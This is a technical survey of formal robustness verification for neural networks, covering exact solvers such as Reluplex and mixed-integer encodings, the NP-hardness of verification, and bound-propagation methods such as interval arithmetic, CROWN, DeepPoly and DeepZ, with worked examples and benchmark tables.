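# Formal Robustness Verification of Large Neural Networks

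## What is to be proved, and the first exact solvers (to 2017)

Robustness verification of a neural network is the mathematical proof that the network gives the same answer on every input in a stated set, usually all the inputs within a small distance of a given one. It is a branch of formal verification, which proves properties of programs instead of testing them on examples. Work on verifying neural networks began around 2010 with networks of about twenty neurons. By the end of the 2010s, exact solvers could handle an image classifier with a hundred thousand neurons if it had been trained for robustness, but they could still fail on one with five hundred.

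Robustness verification is motivated by adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too slight for a person to notice, that make the network switch its answer. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a stop sign that an autonomous vehicle can miss after slight vandalism. Attack programs find such perturbations by following the gradient of the network's scores, but a perturbation may still exist when they find none. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that later attacks have often defeated defences that looked successful when published. A proof covers every attack within the stated set, including attacks not yet devised.

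### Terms

A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. In this field, the function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

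The *perturbation set* contains all inputs that the proof must cover. Usually it is every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε for a given input x₀, radius ε and norm. Under the L∞ norm, each coordinate may change by up to ε independently, so for an image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, every pixel may change by up to a tenth of the brightness range at once. Rotating the image or shifting it one pixel to the left generally produces an input outside this set.

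The *margin* is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, state verification as a minimisation: for the correct class y and each rival class j, find

$$\min_{x}\; f_y(x) - f_j(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

If the minimum is positive for every rival, the network is *locally robust* at x₀. The robustness is only local, so a proof for one photograph does not establish robustness for another.

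A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may also answer "unknown". In practice, verifiers run under a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches the limit also leaves the property undecided, though a longer limit settles more cases. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated ε. It is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. The two bounds are guaranteed to meet only if a complete verifier finishes on every input.

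An *unstable neuron* is a ReLU neuron whose input can be negative or positive within the perturbation set. A stable neuron is linear over the set, because it outputs its input if that input stays positive and 0 if it stays negative. Unstable neurons cause all the difficulty of exact verification. If every neuron were stable, the margin would also be linear over the set, and its minimum over a box could be computed in one pass.

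In this literature, a "large" network may have many perturbed inputs, many layers, many neurons or many parameters (weights and constants), and a method may cope with one kind of size and fail on another. Tjeng and colleagues verified a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 pixels. It has 784 perturbed inputs, three hidden layers, 4,804 neurons and about 166,000 parameters. Its two convolutional layers contain 4,704 of the neurons but fewer than 8,500 of the parameters, because they reuse the same small filters across the image. Even a shallow network can have many neurons and parameters. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. That layer has more than a billion weights and fills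 about 4 GB of memory.

Each measure affects verification differently. Parameters take up memory. Each unstable neuron multiplies the number of cases an exact solver may have to examine. With depth, an approximate method's errors can accumulate from layer to layer. The number of perturbed inputs determines whether it is practical to split the perturbation set into smaller boxes, which works with five inputs but rarely with 784.

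### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to compare the methods. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], which is the L∞ perturbation set of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). It has two hidden neurons and one margin:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2 .$$

Both weighted sums range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. Each can be on or off, which gives four cases, and the margin is linear in each case.

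| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Smallest margin | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 0.5 | x₁ = 1, any x₂ |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 2.5 | everywhere |

In the second row, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, so the sum is at most 2. The third row gives the same bound by symmetry. The true minimum margin is therefore 0.5, and the network is robust. Neuron h₁ reaches 2 at (1, 1) and h₂ reaches 2 at (1, −1), but they cannot both reach 2 at the same point. A method that ignores this will underestimate the margin, which makes the network harder to certify.

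This kind of enumeration is sound and complete, but infeasible for networks of realistic size. The number of cases doubles with each unstable neuron, so two neurons give four cases and 300 would give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The early exact solvers were designed to visit as few of these cases as possible.

### From twenty neurons to Reluplex

Pulina and Tacchella published the first of these attempts in 2010. Their networks used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation. They replaced it with a function made of straight pieces so that they could use an off-the-shelf SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution. When the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, they refined the approximation and ran the solver again. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that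 the method handled networks with at most 20 hidden neurons.

ReLU networks need no such approximation, because the ReLU function already consists of two linear pieces. The obvious encoding represents each neuron as a choice between these pieces, and the solver searches through the combinations. In 2016, Bastani and colleagues avoided this search by considering only a neighbourhood small enough that no neuron switches pieces. This turns the task into a linear program but leaves out most of the inputs of interest.

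Reluplex keeps the full neighbourhood and puts off the choice between the two pieces for as long as it can. It searches for a violation, which in the two-neuron example is a point of the square with h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. If it finds one, that point is a counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, the property is proved. The algorithm extends the simplex method, the classical procedure for systems of linear conditions. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the linear equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges. At each step, the procedure moves an out-of-range variable back into range by adjusting another that still has room to change. It stops when every variable is in range, or when one is out of range and no other can be adjusted to move it back, in which case no solution exists.

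Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU neuron by two variables, b for the value before the activation and f for the value after it. During the search, Reluplex lets its trial values temporarily violate the condition f = max(0, b), as well as the variables' bounds. It first repairs the variables that are out of bounds and then the mismatched pairs, by changing either b or f. It splits the problem into a case with b ≥ 0 and a case with b ≤ 0 only after the same pair has needed repair five times. Their worked example is a network with two hidden neurons whose output always equals its input. To find an input that gives an output between 0.5 and 1, the algorithm starts with every value at 0, raises the output to 0.5, repairs the resulting violations one by one, and arrives at the input 0.5 without splitting.

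The search also tightens ranges as it goes, and this alone settles the two-neuron example. Neither f₁ nor f₂ can exceed 2, so for their sum to reach 2.5, each must be at least 0.5. Both outputs are then positive, which means both ReLUs are switched on. Hence f₁ = x₁ + x₂ and f₂ = x₁ − x₂, and their sum is 2x₁. Reaching 2.5 requires x₁ ≥ 1.25, which lies outside the square, so no counterexample exists. The search establishes this without examining any of the four cases separately.

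Reluplex became known for its test on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs score the possible advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

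General-purpose solvers did badly on these networks. One test used eight simple questions, all of which had a solution, with a limit of four hours per question. The SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none, and Yices and MathSAT answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. According to its logs, it finished quickly only when it could avoid splitting into cases. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each.

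Real safety properties took much longer. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million case splits, and timed out on the other four. Another property, which concerned a single network, took 50 hours. Reluplex also timed out on the property that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. After 11 hours, it did find an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, a discrepancy that simulations had also shown. For every property, the splits nested at most 69 deep on average, although each network had 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons fixed all the others.

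They also tested local robustness at five arbitrarily chosen inputs of one network. For one of these inputs, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1, which is over two thousand times as long for ten times the radius. A stronger property is that no two nearby inputs anywhere get clearly different scores. Proving it requires two copies of the network side by side, and they could do so only for small networks.

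Reluplex is sound and complete in theory, but its implementation uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations when the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues write that this raises confidence in the answer but does not guarantee that it is correct. Researchers still use the ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark and still build on the algorithm, as in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks.

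### The mixed-integer encoding

Gurobi's poor showing on ACAS Xu suggested that ordinary optimisation software could not cope with ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues showed that much depends on how one writes the problem down. They used a mixed-integer linear program: a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. Suppose that a neuron has the input x and the output y = max(0, x), and that x is known to lie between l and u, with l < 0 < u. One extra variable a, equal to 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is on:

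$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

If a = 0, the third constraint forces y to 0, and the second then requires x ≤ 0. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ x, which with the second gives y = x, and the first then requires x ≥ 0. The five conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly. A stable neuron doesn't need the variable a, because it can be encoded as y = x or y = 0.

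The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves a linear program, which is easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the margin, though the bound may be loose. In the two-neuron example, where l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, the bound is −0.5, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive. The solver then fixes a₁. With a₁ = 0, the bound rises to 0.5, which proves that case. With a₁ = 1, it stays at −0.5, so the solver also fixes a₂, and the bound is 0.5 in both remaining cases. The proof therefore needs three cases instead of the four in the table above. The dominant verifiers of the 2020s still split and bound in this way, but they compute the bounds much faster.

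The solver's speed then depends heavily on l and u, because tighter values make more neurons stable and the linear program less loose. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough ranges by interval arithmetic, then solve a linear program for a better range only where the rough one straddles zero. They also compute the ranges over the perturbation set of the given image rather than over all possible images. On the MNIST network with 4,804 neurons, at ε = 0.1, the full method took a mean of 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 58 seconds when ranges were computed over all possible images. Replacing l and u with a symmetric pair −M and M, as three earlier encodings had done, raised the mean to 4,598 seconds, and 3% of the images timed out. Reluplex was two to three orders of magnitude slower than the full method on small MNIST networks.

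The next table gives the main results of Tjeng and colleagues, who used eight processor cores and a limit of 20 minutes per image. "Adversarial training" means training on attacked images, and "certified training" means training that uses computed worst-case bounds in the loss. The error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong under the worst perturbation in the set, and a range means some images timed out. The last row is for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, at ε = 8/255. The other rows are for MNIST at ε = 0.1.

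| Network and training | Neurons | Unstable (mean) | Mean time per image | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 9.74% |
| Fully connected, certified | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 14.36–30.81% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 2.73–2.74% |
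| Residual, certified (CIFAR-10) | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 77.29–77.60% |

Total size predicts very little here. The solver failed on a sixth of the images for the network of 500 neurons, but on only 0.31% for the network of 107,496. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture but were trained differently, and the solver took almost forty times as long on the one with four and a half times as many unstable neurons. The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain the solving time either, because the residual network had the most and was not the slowest. The solver can also drop a rival class when the computed ranges already show that its score can never be the highest. This removed about seven of the nine rivals on average for the residual network and none for the network of 500 neurons.

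Later papers often repeat the figure of a hundred thousand neurons. It comes from a revision of the 2017 paper, since the network itself dates from 2018. That residual network misclassifies 73% of the unperturbed test images, so only about one image in four needed a proof, and its certified accuracy is 22.4%. The training that made it easy to verify also made it a poor classifier. The experiment showed that a complete solver can handle a network of that size when fewer than 2% of the neurons are unstable.

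The results on MNIST are the more solid achievement. For the small convolutional network with certified training, the solver settled all 10,000 test images in about ten hours, giving an exact worst-case error of 4.38%. Projected gradient descent, a strong standard attack, had found errors on only 4.11%. At ε = 0.4, with a network trained for that radius, the attack found errors on 39.22% of the images, but the exact figure was 48.98%, so nearly a thousand images that had survived the attack were not robust. For this reason, exact solvers are still used even though they are slow. The winning entry in the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition, used a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

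### Why the worst case stays hard

Katz and colleagues proved that searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists. If they are right, no exact verifier will be fast on every network.

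Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. Given a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C", one must decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each of the k variables, with 1 for true. A negated variable becomes 1 − x. For a clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, build

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\bigr),$$

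which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The ReLU keeps y at exactly 1 when two or three terms are true. With n clauses, the formula is satisfiable if and only if some assignment brings the sum of the y's to n.

The construction must also exclude inputs such as 0.5. For each variable, it adds g = ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9). Between 0 and 1, this expression equals 0.1 at the two ends and is smaller everywhere else, so requiring g = 0.1 leaves only the values for true and false. (Katz and colleagues print a weaker requirement, that the output lie anywhere between 0 and the small constant. Every x meets it, but requiring equality repairs the argument.) To turn this into a robustness question, let the margin be n + 0.1k minus all the y's and all the g's. It is never negative, and it reaches 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. The network is therefore robust on the unit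 cube, the L∞ ball of radius ½ around the point with every coordinate ½, if and only if the formula cannot be satisfied.

This network has a single hidden layer, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange, in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), proved hardness for one-layer networks with simple specifications and for networks with minimal requirements on their weights. They also noticed a gap in the original proof that the problem is in NP. A counterexample is a list of real numbers, and it can be checked quickly only if its description is short. The original proof did not show that a short counterexample exists whenever there is any counterexample. Their extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies the missing bound on length.

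NP-completeness does not determine how slow the worst case must be. For a lower bound, theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of order n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, also computer-checked.

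Verification remains NP-complete, because that proof never assumed the hypothesis. The refutation does void the argument, based on the construction above, that no verifier can always finish in time subexponential in the number of perturbed inputs. That claim may still be true. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes that the new algorithm does not help with Subset Sum, the problem of choosing some numbers from a list so that they add up to a given target. The best known methods still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for a list of n numbers. A ReLU network can encode Subset Sum too, by keeping the terms that force each input to 0 or 1 and adding the distance between the weighted sum of the inputs and the target, which takes two more neurons. A verifier that was always subexponential in the number of inputs would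 therefore beat every known method for Subset Sum, and the refutation does not show how to build one.

The algorithm will not make verification software any faster either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the algorithm's parameters, it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat the methods that practical SAT solvers already use, and adds in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that P versus NP, the question of whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, is still open.

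Li and colleagues cite a result that limits approximation too. If P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of a network's true robust radius, so every fast method must do badly on some networks. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact L∞ radius for small MNIST networks that had not been trained for robustness. The best fast method then available certified less than half of that radius.

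## Bounds passed from layer to layer (2018–2019)

Around 2018, several research groups gave up completeness in exchange for speed. Their verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin instead of its exact minimum, in time polynomial in the size of the network. A positive bound proves that the network is robust at the given input, but a negative one is inconclusive, because either the true minimum is negative or the bound is just loose. The usefulness of these verifiers therefore depended on how loose their bounds were on networks that people actually train.

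These methods are sound because they work on a *relaxation*, a larger and simpler set that contains every value the network can produce. If the margin is positive everywhere in the larger set, it is positive for every input in the perturbation set. The methods differ mainly in the shape of the relaxation.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation uses a box. It gives every neuron a lower and an upper limit, and computes the limits of each layer from those of the layer before. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the box by its centre μ and its radius r in each coordinate. At the input, μ is the image x₀ and every entry of r is ε. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

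$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r ,$$

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The new limits are l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the limits after it are max(0, l) and max(0, u). The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the two-neuron example, both weighted sums have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so they range from −2 to 2. The outputs h₁ and h₂ then range from 0 to 2, and the margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is well below the true minimum of 0.5 because separate intervals do not capture the fact that the neurons share their inputs and cannot both reach 2 at once.

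Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) give an even simpler example in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. For this reason, Gowal and colleagues subtract the rival class's output weights from those of the correct class before computing the last layer's bounds. That layer then computes the margin directly, which avoids bounding the two scores separately and subtracting afterward.

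The loss compounds with depth. The weight matrix of the two-neuron example, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), shows this when it is applied repeatedly with no ReLU in between. Two applications double each input, because (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. After ten layers, the true range is −32 to 32, but the interval radius doubles at every layer, which gives −1,024 to 1,024. Vorobyov and Ilyushin state that, in general, interval widths grow exponentially with depth, at a rate set by the largest eigenvalue of |W|.

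### Two lines for each neuron

A tighter method has to keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Suppose an unstable neuron has the input z, with l ≤ z ≤ u, and the output h = ReLU(z). The smallest convex set that contains all its input–output pairs is a triangle:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

The triangle's upper edge is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The mixed-integer encoding described earlier gives the same triangle if the on/off variable a may take any value between 0 and 1. Minimising the margin over all the triangles is a linear program, but solving one for every neuron and every image is slow. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which avoided the linear programs. It ran at least a hundred times faster than methods that solved them, with bounds of similar quality.

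Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, improved on it with CROWN. CROWN keeps the upper edge of the triangle but replaces the two lower edges with a single line:

$$a z \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1 .$$

Every slope a in this range gives a valid lower bound, because ReLU(z) is never below az. CROWN chooses a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the two lines. Fast-Lin had always used a = u/(u − l), which makes the lines parallel.

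With these lines in place, CROWN works backwards from the margin to the input:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each output with one of its two lines. If its coefficient is positive, use the lower line, and if it is negative, use the upper line. The result is a linear function of the inputs to that layer's ReLUs, and it never exceeds the margin.
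3. Replace those ReLU inputs with the weighted sums that produce them. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's own inputs are left.
4. The result has the form A·x + d, and it lies below the margin for every x in the perturbation set. Its minimum over an L∞ ball is A·x₀ + d − ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A.

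Step 2 requires l and u for every neuron. CROWN finds them with the same procedure, starting from the first layer and treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output. Computing these intermediate ranges takes most of the running time. Zhang and colleagues repeat the whole calculation in a binary search over ε to find the largest radius CROWN can certify.

In the two-neuron example, both outputs have the coefficient −1, so CROWN uses the upper lines. With l = −2 and u = 2 these are h₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and h₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Hence

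$$m \;\ge\; 2.5 - \tfrac12(x_1+x_2) - 1 - \tfrac12(x_1-x_2) - 1 \;=\; 0.5 - x_1 \;\ge\; -0.5 .$$

The x₂ terms cancel, which they could not do under interval arithmetic, and the bound rises from −1.5 to −0.5. It is still negative, so CROWN cannot prove this true property either. The remaining error comes from the upper lines, which touch the ReLU only at the two ends of its input range. At the corner (1, 1), the first neuron's input is at the upper end of its range, so its line is exact. The second neuron's input is 0 there, and its line allows an output of 1 where the real output is 0. The two errors add up to 1 everywhere along the edge x₁ = 1.

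The final bounds depend heavily on the quality of the intermediate ranges. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate ranges with interval ones in MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, at ε = 0.02. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer network.

The method also works with activations other than the ReLU. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, Zhang and colleagues use tangents and chords of the curve as the two lines. This took about 20% longer than the ReLU version.

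### One bound, several derivations

Researchers from program analysis and from optimisation reached nearly the same algorithm. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) started from abstract interpretation, which runs a program on whole sets of values at once. Their system, DeepPoly, stores two linear inequalities and two numerical limits for each neuron. It allows only one lower inequality because keeping both lower edges of the triangle could make the number of constraints grow very quickly from layer to layer. DeepPoly and CROWN both choose the lower line by area, and they differ only when u = −l, where DeepPoly takes a = 0 and CROWN takes a = 1. The paper's worked example begins with the same two neurons as the example here. DeepPoly bounds the sum of these neurons by 3, which again gives a margin of −0.5.

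DeepPoly also rounds its arithmetic outwards, so that floating-point errors cannot make it prove a false property. Singh and colleagues used it to prove robustness against rotations of an image, by splitting the range of angles into small pieces and verifying each one.

A year earlier, the same group had built a verifier called DeepZ, which needs no backward pass. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), represent the possible values of a layer as a *zonotope*. Each neuron's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols e₁, e₂, …, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. Different neurons can share a symbol, so the representation records what they have in common. Linear layers are exact. For an unstable ReLU, DeepZ adds one new symbol:

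$$h = \lambda z + \mu + \mu\, e_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-u\,l}{2(u-l)} .$$

In the example, x₁ = e₁, x₂ = e₂, and λ = μ = ½. Then h₁ + h₂ = e₁ + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄, which is at most 3, so the margin bound is again −0.5. The formula describes the band between two parallel lines of slope λ, which is the same relaxation Fast-Lin uses. On a network that both could handle, DeepZ was as precise as Fast-Lin and up to 2.5 times faster.

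In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) took the dual of the linear program over the triangles. Each *dual variable* is a multiplier attached to a constraint. Any allowed set of multipliers gives a valid lower bound, though some give tighter bounds than others. They showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces an allowed set. At each unstable neuron, the pass multiplies a coefficient of one sign by u/(u − l) and a coefficient of the other sign by a free number α between 0 and 1.

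*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that α is the slope of CROWN's lower line. Wong and Kolter fixed this slope at u/(u − l), which gives Fast-Lin, while CROWN sets it by its own rule. Later methods optimise the slopes for each image. Doing so would not improve the bound in the two-neuron example, because its margin uses only the upper lines.

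In larger networks, the choice of slope makes a moderate difference. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on 100 images per network, leaving out those the network misclassified. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified L∞ radius rose from 0.0082 with Fast-Lin to 0.0100 with CROWN, and the time rose from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network of the same width, the radius rose by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. Both CIFAR-10 radii are less than half of 1/255, the smallest change in brightness an 8-bit image can store.

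### Cost and size

The table below compares the methods on a fully connected network with m layers of n neurons each. Times are for one image and omit constant factors.

| Method | Time | Memory beyond the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | m n² | Two numbers per neuron |
| Zonotopes | Up to m² n³ | One coefficient for each neuron in a layer and each noise symbol |
| CROWN | m² n³ | n² for each matrix of coefficients |
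| Best ranges by linear programming | Two linear programs per neuron | One linear program covering all earlier layers |

Doubling a network's width multiplies computation time by four for intervals and by eight for CROWN. Doubling the depth multiplies it by two for intervals and by four for CROWN, because CROWN needs a separate backward pass to the input for every layer. For zonotopes, computation time also depends on ε, because a larger perturbation set makes more neurons unstable and each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol. On an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, DeepZ took 5 seconds per image at ε = 0.1 and 17 seconds at ε = 0.3. The share of images it could prove robust fell from 97% to 37%.

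CROWN can need more memory than a network's parameter count suggests. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's model, peak memory grows as n²(L + k), where n is the width, L is the number of weight matrices, and k is the number of coefficient matrices held at the same time. A convolutional layer has few weights, but its coefficient matrix can have an entry for every pair of input and output neurons. Expressing 100,000 neurons in terms of 100,000 earlier ones takes ten billion coefficients, which fill 40 GB at four bytes each unless the program processes them in batches.

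Wong and Kolter's procedure also requires more computation for larger images, because it needs one pass through the network for every input dimension and another for every unstable neuron. They wrote that this was "completely infeasible" for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. At the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, each photograph has 150,528 inputs.

The largest networks handled in this period reflect these limitations. CROWN handled a network with just over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. DeepZ handled 88,500 neurons in an average of 133 seconds, and proved robustness at ε = 0.1 for 97% of the first 100 MNIST test images. Gowal and colleagues used intervals on the largest network, which had 1.8 million neurons and 8 million parameters. It classified ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and the perturbation was only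 ε = 1/255. The certified accuracy was 6.13%, against 0.1% for random guessing, and the network misclassified 84% of the unperturbed images. A complete solver was too slow to determine how much loose bounds had lowered the certified accuracy.

Both record networks had been trained to be easy to verify. Ordinary networks, even small ones, gave much worse results. Wong and Kolter tested their bound on a conventionally trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1 and could not certify any images. An attack caused errors on 82% of the images, so up to 18% may have been robust.

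How loose a bound is depends on the network as much as on the method. Interval bounds, for example, can be almost exact on a network trained with those bounds in its loss. On one such MNIST network at ε = 0.3, they bounded the worst-case error at 8.21%, and a mixed-integer solver lowered that bound only to 8.05%. The gap was larger on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, where intervals gave 55.88% and the solver gave 49.98%.

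### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues proved a limit on how far better lines, tighter ranges or better dual variables can close the gap for networks without special training. They considered every method that replaces each activation separately with a convex set over the range of its input. The best such set is the smallest one, which for the ReLU is the triangle. Let p* be the minimum margin when every neuron may take any value in its triangle. Intervals, zonotopes, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly all use larger sets, so none of them can give a bound above p*.

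Dual methods have the same limit. Under mild conditions, the best dual bound for the relaxed problem equals p*. Salman and colleagues also proved the less obvious result that this holds for the dual of the *original* problem, in which every activation is exact. The dual adds a linear penalty for violating each activation's equation, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it. Taking the dual therefore has the same effect as replacing each ReLU with its triangle relaxation. The theorem also covers sigmoid, tanh and several other activations.

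In the two-neuron example, CROWN's bound already reaches this barrier. At the input (1, 0), both weighted sums equal 1, and the triangle allows any output from 1 to 1.5. Setting h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 gives a margin of −0.5, so p* is at most −0.5. CROWN's lower bound is also −0.5, so p* is exactly −0.5. The ranges of the two sums cannot be tightened to improve this, because −2 and 2 are the true limits of both.

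To measure the barrier on real networks, Salman and colleagues computed p* itself. They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron to get the best possible ranges, and then one for every rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows results for MNIST networks with only two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The third column gives the share of test images on which an attack found an error. The last three columns give upper bounds on the worst-case error, so lower is better. The mixed-integer solver had a time limit of one hour per image.

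| Training | ε | Attack | Mixed-integer solver | Best relaxation (p*) | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the adversarially trained network, the best relaxation certified about 10% more of the images than the fast bound did, but missed another 27% that the mixed-integer solver proved robust. Salman and colleagues conclude that perfecting this kind of relaxation does not significantly close the gap. That is fair for ordinary and adversarial training, especially given how much computation the best relaxation takes. In the last row, however, the best relaxation almost matches the exact result, although the network there misclassifies 39% of the unperturbed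 images.

For ten images from each dataset, they also compared certified radii with the smallest perturbations an attack could find. For MNIST models with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. For all the CIFAR-10 models, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified one. Part of this gap may exist because the attack doesn't always find the nearest counterexample.

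Salman and colleagues give three reasons why the bounds are loose. The relaxation treats the ranges of a layer's neurons as a box, which ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. Errors in early ranges widen later ones, and every unstable neuron adds more error. Branch-and-bound removes unstable neurons by splitting on them, and multi-neuron relaxations constrain several neurons of a layer jointly.

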